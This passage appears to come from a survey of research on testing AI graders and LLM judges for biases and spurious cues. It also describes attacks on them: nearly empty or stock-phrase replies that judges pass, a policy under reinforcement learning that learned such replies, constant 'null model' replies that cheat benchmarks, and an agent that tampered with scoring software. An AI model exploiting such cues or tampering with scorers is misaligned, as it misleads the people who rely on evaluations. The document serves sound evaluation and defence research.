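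Dev and colleagues tried the program on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the four judges' average share of items with the expected verdict on three benchmarks: FORTRESS (misuse that threatens national security or public safety), HarmBench (harmful content) and PERSUADE (school essays scored from 1 to 6).

| Version of the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
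|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| New layout (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes. The HarmBench and PERSUADE results seem to support this, but the FORTRESS results suggest the opposite. The judges also gave the expected score to only 37.5% of the unedited PERSUADE copies, so layout can't have caused most of the misses on that benchmark. The results for quality changes are more worrying, because half of the FORTRESS verdicts were wrong after a rewrite that should have reversed them.

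The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, consists of records of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks in several steps. One model planned a series of edits to these records and another made them. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. On 16 records with an inserted violation, three judges each gave the right verdict on 14, and Opus on 11. On 16 records edited to satisfy the rubric, three judges each gave the right verdict on 15, and Gemini on 12. No judge did well on every benchmark, but 10 to 16 items from each benchmark are too few to rank the judges reliably.

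In larger tests of their grader of short written answers, Walsh and Ivan edited 545 student responses whose scores averaged 3.11 out of 5. Restating the scenario at the end of each response made the responses 77% longer and raised the average by 0.01. Pasting in a second copy of the response lowered the average by 0.29. An earlier study of a different kind of essay grader had found that the same edit raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average by 0.17.

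They also paired each response with the wrong question, which should lower its score. The average fell to 1.69 when the new question assessed a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it assessed the same one, so an off-topic answer could still earn a middling score by displaying the right skill. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system. Still, their results show that a grader can do well on many invariance tests and also respond to content.

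### Cues that researchers have documented

CALM, Ye and colleagues' testing framework, covers 12 biases. These include position, length, the names of well-known models, claims about what most people prefer, irrelevant details, emotional tone, and whether the author belongs to a minority group. The six judges changed their verdicts more often on general preference data than on factual questions. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in the preference data were closer in quality, so a small influence was enough to change the verdict.

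The size of a bias can also depend on the task. Norman and colleagues found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared chatbot replies, its choices were only about 4 percentage points from an even split between positions. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model strongly preferred whichever of two summaries came second.

To measure the effect of apologies, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed 11 judges, all from 2024 or earlier, two copies of a reply, identical except that one began with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this". The right verdict was a tie. Most judges preferred the copy with the apology, but Command R preferred the one without, and Command R Plus nearly always called a tie.

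Showing that judges favour their own style is harder, because a model that writes good answers should give them high scores. A judge may also miss its own mistakes simply because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer to the same question from a similarly capable model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares how a judge treats its own and other models' outputs that are equally predictable to it, and finds that some self-preference remains.

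Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored one another's selections. Without labels, and after adjustments for selection quality and judge harshness, the eight judges whose scores varied enough to be useful did not favour their own selections overall. But all ten gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

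| Cue | Most recent measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Of 908 comparisons in which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 | *BayesJudge* |
| Length | Correlation between length difference and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges | Norman and colleagues |
| Format | 50–62% expected verdicts after layout changes, 68% on unedited copies (HarmBench) | Dev and colleagues |
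| Apology | Net preference of up to 98% between near-identical replies; up to 15 points on a model's win rate | Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant |
| Claimed author | "Your own" scores 0.29–0.57 points above "another language model" on a 7-point scale | Chae and colleagues |
| Own style | Self-preference ratio of 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions, for the most predictable outputs (1 means no preference) | *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* |

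These effects are on different scales, so the table doesn't show which cue matters most. The length result comes from comparing existing answers, not edited pairs, so differences in quality could have masked an effect.

### Tests that withhold the answer

An overseer can also isolate a cue by hiding the rest of the input. In a partial-input test, the grader is given only one part, such as the rubric or metadata like the author and date. The overseer can instead train a simple model to predict the grader's verdicts from that part alone. If the model succeeds, something other than the answer is associated with the verdicts. Lin's blank answer sheets were a test of this kind, and the judges passed it by giving every sheet a zero.

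Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied the idea to rubrics. They used a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, to grade whether answers in medical conversations met criteria written by clinicians. They then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of each criterion alone. On criteria not used in training, the classifier scored above 0.5 on standard measures and sometimes above 0.8, even after adjustment for unequal numbers of passes and fails. Rubrics for research questions gave similar results.

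A judge is not necessarily at fault if a classifier can predict its verdicts from the wording of the criteria. When a criterion requires an exact drug dose, few answers will meet it, so even a perfect judge's verdicts will be partly predictable from the criterion's wording. One way to check is to train the same classifier on expert verdicts for the same answers. If the judge's verdicts are much easier to predict than the experts', the wording is probably influencing the judge.

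Bagaria and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to address the problem of difficulty. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it, but the judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some failures may come from badly constructed pairs, since a small model wrote them and the researchers describe only a qualitative check. The results are strong evidence against using this judge for this task, but they provide little evidence about larger, newer judges.

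### Why not ask the judge?

A judge's written reasons can hide a cue's influence, although reading them would be easier than running all these experiments. Marioriyad and colleagues showed this in a test with invented dates. They also tried five other kinds of label: the answer's source, and its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The six judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. Each judge compared pairs of factual answers and pairs of stories, then compared them again with the two labels swapped.

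The researchers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change after the swap. Their tables instead give the difference in how often the judge chose the first answer, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 30 of 100 verdicts moved towards the educated author and 10 moved away, the table would show a difference of 20 percentage points, although 40 verdicts had changed. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written reasons that mention the label.

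On stories, labelling one author as educated and the other as uneducated shifted Qwen3's verdicts by 74 points, and 13% of its reasons mentioned the label. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted by 65 points, and 1.5% of its reasons mentioned the label. Gemma's verdicts shifted by 45 points in favour of stories labelled as human rather than machine-written, and 1.5% of its reasons mentioned that label. Age labels shifted verdicts by up to 29 points, while gender had only small and inconsistent effects. None of the judges' reasons mentioned age or gender.

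The judges sometimes mentioned the labels more often in their reasons on factual answers. Qwen3 mentioned education in 76% of its reasons and Gemma in 58%, though no other judge exceeded 7%. But a mention was not good evidence of influence. Qwen3 also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, yet swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points. Averaged over all judges and labels, the acknowledgment rate was 10% on factual answers and 2% on stories, where the shifts in choices were larger.

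The title *The Judge Who Never Admits* is therefore too strong, although it fits the earlier study, *The Silent Judge*, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never mentioned a label. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The prompt asked for only a brief reason, which may explain some of the omissions. Ye and colleagues also found cases in which a judge's stated reason for preferring an answer was its citations, which were fake. A judge's reasons can suggest cues to test, but an overseer can't tell from them whether a cue had an effect.

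### Edits that change too much

Critics of counterfactual tests point out that an edit rarely changes only one feature. A longer answer often explains more, and a grader may be right to reward that. The harness has this problem, since its longer versions contain additional explanation. Walsh and Ivan's rewrites changed length along with vocabulary. Their simplest versions scored 0.22 points lower than the originals but were also about a fifth shorter. A language model that rewrites answers may also introduce its own phrasing, and the grader could be reacting to that.

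Some tests avoid the problem because they don't rewrite the answer. Swapping the order of two answers or the labels attached to them cannot alter their quality, and inserting a fixed sentence alters little else. When changing a feature requires a rewrite, an overseer can compare the original and rewritten answers. Ye and colleagues told their rewriting model to preserve an answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning. Human reviewers of the harness's edits corrected 14 of the 16 AgentHarm records with inserted violations, mostly because the rewriting model's safety training had interfered. They accepted all the edits for the other three benchmarks unchanged. A stricter check would have experts score both versions without knowing which is the original.

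An overseer can also have several independent models make the same change. If the score moves by a similar amount whichever model rewrites the answer, the habits of any one model are unlikely to explain the shift. This evidence is weaker when the models share habits, as language models trained on similar text may well do. As a further control, the overseer can have each model paraphrase the answer without changing the feature under test, then compare the resulting change in score with the change from the intended edit.

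Careful controls can greatly change the result of a bias test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that earlier tests of length bias changed the quality of the answers as well as their length. When they lengthened replies without changing the meaning, no model's win rate moved by more than 2.5 points. In direct comparisons, most of the judges that reacted to the added length preferred the shorter originals.

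### Cues nobody thought to test

The harder objection to answer is that an overseer must already suspect the cue phrase before testing it by adding it to 100 answers. A grader can pass tests for position, length and apologies and still respond to that phrase. The catalogue of known cues keeps growing, and an overseer can easily rerun the whole set whenever the grader changes. A confirmed cue can also guide attempts to repair the grader internally, but none of this helps with cues that are not yet in the catalogue.

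Broad edits such as paraphrases are a partial remedy, because they alter many features at once and can expose a grader's dependence on wording without anyone naming the words. This works best for common cues. If the overseer paraphrased 100 random bad answers, only about two would have contained the flawed grader's phrase. Removing it would flip about two verdicts, which the overseer could easily mistake for noise. To find a cue this rare, the overseer needs better guesses about what to test, and researchers have begun to use programs that propose new cues.

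## The case for searching automatically for cues nobody has listed

A language model can read hundreds of scored answers and suggest features that the high-scoring ones share. Most of its suggestions will be wrong, but a wrong suggestion wastes only the effort of testing it. Researchers who favour automatic search therefore let models suggest features freely and use counterfactual pairs to reject the wrong ones.

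*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that ranked first at the time on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The method needs only the model's inputs and scores.

### What counts as a bias

Wang and colleagues measure every candidate feature A in two ways. A language model rewrites answers to each prompt x into counterfactual pairs, with the feature (y₁) and without it (y₀):

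R(A) = mean of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a reference judge prefers y₁, counting a tie as half

R(A), the bias strength, is the average amount by which the feature raises the reward r. A feature is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model rewards something the reference judge rates poorly. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for human experts, who would cost far more. Without the judge, the search would mostly report good features, such as greater accuracy, because these should raise the reward too.

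Skywork-V2-8B uses the logistic formula for preferences, so an R(A) of 1 means a predicted chance of about 73% that an annotator would choose the version with the feature.

This definition is narrower than that of a spurious cue, as the example of the invented grader with the rare flaw shows. Adding its cue phrase raises the chance of a pass from 90% to 100% for a good answer and from 10% to 100% for a bad one. If there are equal numbers of good and bad answers and a pass counts as 1, R(A) is 0.5, a large effect. But the phrase has no bearing on quality, so a competent reference judge should be indifferent to it. J(A) would then be about 0.5, and the search would discard the flaw.

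### Proposal, testing, selection and mutation

Wang and colleagues wrote a list of 20 topics, such as Python debugging, conspiracy theories and medical advice, and used language models to generate user prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model, the proposer, then received several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and listed features that distinguished the high-scoring answers from the others.

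The researchers did not tell the proposer that they were looking for biases, because it might have repeated the ones already in the literature. They also reversed the scores so that the highest-reward answers appeared to be the worst, which encouraged the proposer to look for faults in them. After merging suggestions that meant the same thing, they had 64 candidates per topic.

To test these candidates cheaply, they used a single rewriting model, GPT-5 mini, and small batches of 16 or 32 prompts. They dropped up to 40% of candidates for having the lowest R(A) and up to 30% for having the highest J(A). They then kept the 16 with the best combinations of the two measures, favouring candidates that no other beat on both.

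A language model then wrote four variations of each surviving candidate, and the next round of selection included both the variations and the candidates they came from. Four rounds of mutation brought the total to 320 candidates per topic, and ten of these went on to validation.

Wang and colleagues validated the candidate features on new prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. If ten features have no effect, testing each at the usual 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false finding. The researchers therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. They required a significant result on both measures, then removed duplicates and kept only features that people would find undesirable.

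The researchers then tested the remaining features more strictly, on prompts the search had never used. An effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, in case one had made a mistake. The researchers doubled the median of the three p-values, multiplied the result by 17, the number of candidates, and required the product to be below 0.01, so the median had to be below about 0.0003.

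### What the search found

The 17 candidates came from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of the candidates passed the final test on both measures. The table lists six of the 17, with separate results for rewrites by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

| Added feature | Topic | R(A) | J(A) | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
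| Unsourced quotation from an official | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | No |
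| Long, wordy bullet points | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

The last row shows why one rewriter isn't enough. Wordy bullet points had the largest effect in the study with GPT-5 mini's rewrites, but most of that effect disappeared with the other two rewriters, so GPT-5 mini had probably changed something else as well.

"Hope this helps!" is a real example of a phrase that a flawed grader rewards. It reliably raised the reward by almost a full point, while the reference judge was exactly neutral about it. An overseer would surely want to know this, yet the phrase counts as a failed candidate.

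Two of the confirmed biases also have weaker support than the other eight. Wang and colleagues tested R(A) and J(A) separately, so a feature could pass each test with a different pair of rewriters. This happened with the encouragement to gather evidence and with descriptions of mistakes that get people caught when they misbehave. For both features, only GPT-5 mini's rewrites clearly raised the reward and also made the judge less favorable.

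A person would have been least likely to guess the triple-space bias. It began with a typo in one of the sampled answers, which led the proposer to suggest "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model penalized such errors (R(A) was −0.40), but the candidate survived because the judge penalized them more heavily than most features (J(A) was 0.06). Mutation turned it into repeated or doubled words, with an R(A) of −0.76 and a J(A) of 0, and then into extra spacing between words, with an R(A) of 0.91 and a J(A) of 0.22. The next mutation was triple spaces, with an R(A) of 0.41 and a J(A) of 0.03.

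When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, R(A) ranged from 2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was positive on 13 topics, but its average over all 20 was only about 0.07. An auditor who mixed the topics together could easily have concluded that spacing didn't affect the reward model's scores. Similarly, their check on known formatting cues found that the model scored lists higher in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

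A confirmed description can also be too narrow. The unsourced quotations made the researchers suspect that the reward model favoured invented details in general. They wrote that feature by hand, before seeing any results from the final test, and found an R(A) of 2.52 and a J(A) of 0.16. The search had found only one example of this broader bias, and it took a person to recognise the general pattern. The bias seems more dangerous than odd spacing, because a model in training could easily learn to make up convincing details.

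Wang and colleagues also checked whether mutation helped, by comparing their search with one that tested 320 candidates in a single round. Their deeper search did best, a search of intermediate depth came second, and the single-round search came last. They ran each version only once, on a few productive topics, so the result is weak evidence that mutation helps, though the idea is plausible.

### Would the search notice a planted cue?

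A search for biases may miss many more than it finds. To estimate what their search missed, Wang and colleagues planted cues for it to find. The three cues were opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used the same model as both the reward model and the reference, adding a fixed bonus for the cue in the first role and subtracting the same amount in the second. They then added random noise to both scores and checked whether the proposer suggested the planted cue.

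The proposer often suggested the cue even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the scores contained almost no information about the cue, the proposer must have had some other reason to suggest it. A language model might suggest headers and lists anyway because they are conspicuous. Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that the proposer does not strictly pick out features that separate high-scoring from low-scoring answers.

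How often the cue appeared mattered more. The proposer did best when many of the sampled answers had the cue and many did not, and it did poorly when the cue was rare or nearly universal. Each condition had only ten trials, so eight successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. The test covered only the proposal step, so it can't show whether mutation makes up for this weakness.

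The flawed grader's phrase appears in 2% of answers. A proposer given eight answers to a prompt would have about a 15% chance of seeing the phrase at least once (1 − 0.98⁸). Even then, the answer containing it would differ from the other seven in many other ways. Mutation might reach the phrase from a similar cue, as it reached triple spaces from a typo, but it found triple spaces by luck.

### Other ways to generate and test candidates

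*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for cues that affect a model's verdicts but are missing from its stated reasoning. Six models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. The same method would work for any pass-or-fail verdict, although the inputs in this study weren't AI outputs.

Their proposer, OpenAI's o3, received only 30 inputs per task and none of the verdicts, so it suggested features that could plausibly matter rather than features associated with high scores. For each feature, a rewriting model made two versions of every input, one promoting the feature and one removing it. A statistical test then compared the numbers of verdicts that flipped in each direction, which should be about equal if the feature has no effect. Starting with small samples and dropping unpromising features early saved about a third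 of the cost.

A feature counted as hidden if the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the verdict had flipped. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants who described a minority religion than for those who described a majority one, and cited religion in 12.4% of the relevant responses. The search also found gender and race effects that other researchers had already found by hand, and some effects they had not found, such as those of Spanish-language ability in hiring and formal writing in loan applications. The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 points, and about a third have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

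Arcuschin and colleagues also planted cues by secretly instructing a model to favour or penalise a feature without mentioning it. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because the program that checked the model's reasoning wrongly marked the cue as mentioned. But somebody had already put all of these cues into words for the instructions, so the 85% success rate may not apply to stranger ones.

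In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a judge's mistakes to look for new biases. They started with seven known biases and had a "teacher" model rewrite the wrong answer in each pair to exploit one of them. When the judge under test chose the wrong answer, they asked it to explain its choice, then to explain that explanation. The teacher read these explanations and named new biases, which the next round started from.

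Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, with fewer in the larger versions of the same model. These counts are probably too high. The researchers kept a bias if adding it to wrong answers raised the judge's error rate by any amount, and a rewrite with no real effect would do that about half the time by chance. Still, the average error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

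Length might explain much of the effect. On a separate benchmark, the rewrites raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it was only 27.9% after the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to their original length. They take the remaining rise as evidence that length is not the key factor. But cutting an answer also removes some of the biased material, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect length caused.

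They also used ten of the biases to build JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 difficult pairs. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them and Doubao-Seed-1.6, a model from ByteDance, in 20.4%. The researchers kept only pairs that had misled another model, so these figures exaggerate how often judges fail on ordinary answers. The ten biases came from a model with just 1.5 billion parameters, so the results suggest that cues found in a small model can also affect larger ones.

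UNMASK traced several shortcuts in the text classifiers BERT and RoBERTa. Its proposer had to write each candidate cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A program can run this code on a whole dataset, so a cue can be tested even if few of the samples the proposer read contained it. Ravuru and Srivastava first looked for features associated with a label and checked that the association held in a separate part of the data. They then checked whether the classifier still chose that label on texts where the feature was present but the label was wrong. Only features that passed went on to the more demanding editing test. On sentiment classification, the search correctly found that the classifier used none of the candidate features.

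This kind of screening would work very well on the flawed grader. The overseer's 1,000 labelled answers include ten bad ones with the cue phrase, and the grader passed all ten, which would happen by chance about once in ten billion tries. A program could check every short phrase in the dataset, perhaps a million of them, without anyone having to suspect this one, and chance would still produce a result that extreme in only about one in 10,000 such searches. But the cue must be something code can detect, such as a fixed phrase, and the labels must be correct. Ravuru and Srivastava have tried only the statistical steps on reward-model data, so they have not shown that any reward model uses the features they found there.

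The searches above have to start again for each grader, and most of their findings are recorded in a list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain a particular reward model's choices. Given two answers and told which one scored higher, the explainer names features that might account for the difference. The researchers test whether adding each feature to the lower-scoring answer raises its score, and whether removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer lowers its score. They then train the explainer to produce more explanations like the ones that passed.

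Training the explainers helped only somewhat. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed the tests in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without such training. More than half of the suggestions therefore failed at least one test, and most of those failures sounded plausible. An overseer who accepted the suggestions without testing them would have a mostly wrong list.

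Some searches don't rely on a language model's guesses. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features, many of which people can name. Researchers can train one on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent whole responses, and check which features predict a grader's scores. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to describe the preferences in human feedback data. A feature found this way may only be correlated with the score, so researchers still need to test whether it affects the score. Wang and colleagues had less success when they looked for undesirable autoencoder features that raised the reward, though they consider the approach worth pursuing. Other researchers train sparse autoencoders on the grader's own activations, which requires access to its internals.

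Christian and colleagues compared reward models using the most thorough search, which scores every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary as a complete answer. It needs no proposer and cannot miss a one-token answer. Searches of this kind have shown that reward models overvalue common words and that their rankings change with the wording of the prompt. Searching longer answers this way quickly becomes impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token answers.

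| Search | Source of candidates | Cues it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Sampled answers, sorted by reward | Rare cues, and cues that the reference judge likes or ignores |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | A few inputs, without the verdicts | Cues that seem irrelevant to the task |
| Lai and colleagues | A judge's explanations of its mistakes | Cues that the judge never hints at |
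| Ravuru and Srivastava | Training texts, without the labels | Cues that a line of code cannot detect |
| He and colleagues | Pairs of answers ranked by the reward model | Cues that rarely differ within a pair |
| Christian and colleagues | The whole vocabulary | Anything longer than one token |

### Cues that the proposer can't describe or the judge shares

Critics can fairly say that most of these searches replace the limits of a person's imagination with those of a language model. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that a bias the model does not think of will go untested, and they regard this problem as inherent in automated proposals. They suggest adding ideas from experts in the field and borrowing the kind of mutation that Wang and colleagues use.

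Wang and colleagues also accept that they probably haven't found every cue, since 13 of their 20 topics produced no candidates. But they argue from the planted-cue test that their search is unlikely to have missed anything obvious and pervasive. That seems right for familiar features such as lists, the kind they planted, but the test is much weaker evidence about pervasive cues that no one has a word for. A fairer test would plant cues that the people running the search don't know about, as some researchers have done with human auditors.

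Larger samples help the search find uncommon cues. Lai and colleagues ran one round of their search on a quarter of a large benchmark and found 12 biases in Mistral 7B; on the whole benchmark, they found 27. For Llama 3.1 8B, the count almost levelled off sooner, reaching 19 on half the benchmark and 21 on all of it. Once the count levels off, this search has little left to find in that dataset, but a different proposer might find other biases.

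Wang and colleagues point out that their method can compare any two models and report features that one scores higher and the other scores lower. Because it searches for disagreement, it will miss any bias that the reward model and the reference judge share. If Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reference judge, also gave higher scores to answers with invented details, J(A) would be above 0.5 and the search would count those details as an improvement.

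Wang and colleagues reply that the choice of judge should not matter much if the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. They print randomly chosen pairs so that readers can confirm that the rewritten answers are worse. The pairs are mostly convincing, although suggesting a mental health professional isn't clearly a flaw in every conversation about conspiracy theories. But the pairs only cover biases that the search reported. The search discarded biases that the judge approved of, and readers can't check those.

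One solution is to use answers whose quality doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Lai and colleagues add each feature to an answer already known to be wrong, often in mathematics or coding, so a judge that switches to it has made a mistake regardless of how other models judge it. Their rewrites occasionally turned a wrong answer into a right one, but the share of pairs with matching answers rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. This approach is much less useful for advice, essays or political opinions, which have no answer key and where Wang and colleagues found several of their biases.

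It is also unclear which discoveries matter in practice. Wang and colleagues note that a model in training may never learn to put three spaces between words, because it almost never writes that way to begin with. They think such biases are still worth knowing about, since it is hard to predict what will emerge under optimisation. An optimiser can exploit a cue without describing it, so it is useful for finding cues that a proposer misses.

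## The case for attacking the grader

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, challenged people to fool its automated essay scorer, e-rater (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001, *Stumping E-Rater*). The 27 writers included linguistics professors, students and ETS assessment specialists. ETS told them how e-rater worked, including particular words it looked for, and they tried to write some essays that it would score too high and others that it would score too low.

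Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, marked all 63 essays on the usual scale of 1 to 6. Writers expected 30 of the essays to score too high, and e-rater gave 26 of these a higher score than the readers did. Six of the 26 gaps were half a point, and eight were two points or more. The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs. Attempts to make e-rater score an essay too low worked in only 10 of 24 cases. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement against machine scoring by an association of English teachers, notes that some essays with e-rater's top score got very low marks from the readers.

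Researchers who favour this approach think a grader deserves trust only after capable opponents have tried to get high scores for bad outputs. On the challenge essays, e-rater's scores correlated with the two readers' scores at 0.42 and 0.37, while the readers' scores correlated with each other at 0.82. But when Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) evaluated a later version on more than 750,000 ordinary GRE essays, it agreed with human readers overall about as closely as the readers agreed with each other. Improvements to e-rater may explain part of the difference, but test-takers writing in good faith rarely repeat the same paragraph five times in an essay, so their essays are a poor test of how e-rater handles repetition.

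ETS used the results to repair the scorer. Powers and colleagues report that later versions flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human readers. Ramineni and colleagues used flags for problems such as repetition, irrelevance and unusual length, and caught at least 93% of the essays that human readers had given a zero.

### Replies that deserve nothing

The easiest attack is to give the grader an empty reply, or the same reply to every question. Experts don't need to label these replies, because they are wrong for any question. Lin's judges gave blank answer sheets a zero every time, but other judges have done much worse.

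Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem by accident while training a model by reinforcement learning. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a stock phrase for introducing a solution, and the judge kept rewarding them. The researchers then tested judges on five sets of questions with ten nearly empty replies, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening. The table shows how often some of the judges passed these replies, and how well their verdicts agreed with people's on 500 ordinary answers. The worst case is the highest pass rate for any one reply on any one set of questions.

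| Judge | Agreement with people (κ) | Nearly empty replies passed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it passed about two-thirds of replies that contained no answer. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had lower agreement with people, as measured by kappa, but was far harder to fool. An overseer who chose between the two by kappa would have picked the 72B model, the wrong one for a training run. The ordinary answers used to measure kappa presumably included few, if any, replies like these, so kappa could not reflect the flaw.

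Asking the judges to reason before answering and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably help. This combination lowered the 72B model's pass rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference solution, eliminated the problem for the 72B model on school arithmetic. On open-ended reasoning questions, it only lowered that model's pass rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

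Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM-7B to repair the flaw. They took 20,000 solutions written by a model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to an existing set of 160,000 training examples. None of the fragments matched the ten test replies. The repair worked, and the grader's agreement with people stayed high. But an earlier grader, Multi-sub RM, passed only 1.1% of the test replies after training the same base model on the original 160,000 examples alone. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore came from ordinary training on the task, and adding the fragments removed most of the remaining errors.

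A grader that rejects simple constant replies can still pass a carefully designed one. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question, on three benchmarks judged by a version of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's replies with a reference model's, constant replies written to persuade the judge of their merit won less than 1% of the time. A constant reply designed to confuse the judge about which text it was comparing had a win rate of 76.8%, and an automated search raised this to 86.5%. The best verified score for a real model at the time was 57.5%. The same approach scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, both at or above the best real models' scores.

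These AlpacaEval figures include a correction meant to stop models from winning by writing long replies. Without it, the final null model's win rate was 76.9%. The correction added almost ten points because the cheating reply was short, so correcting for one known cue made a different attack more effective.

The same kind of test works on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. An agent that solves no tasks should score zero. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit the software that runs and scores such tests. It solved no tasks but scored 100% or nearly 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The researchers blame poor isolation between the agent and the system that scores it. Even a developer who understands every line of a scoring script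 could therefore get worthless results if the agent can tamper with the script or its inputs.

### Human red teams

A red team is a group of people whose job is to attack a system. Using one costs more than testing the grader on a batch of empty replies, but people can combine knowledge of the subject with guesses about how the grader works to write bad answers that look like serious attempts. Some of the essays that fooled e-rater used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences while rambling or missing the point.

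The e-rater challenge is still a good model for such a test. The writers had to predict whether each essay would score too high or too low, and explain why, which made it harder to present a lucky result as a successful method. Their explanations also gave ETS specific weaknesses to investigate. The readers knew the general purpose of the study but not the aim of any particular essay, so they had little chance to exaggerate the gap between their scores and e-rater's. Because some writers tried to get scores that were too low, the study also found good writing that e-rater undervalued. According to NCTE, this included essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

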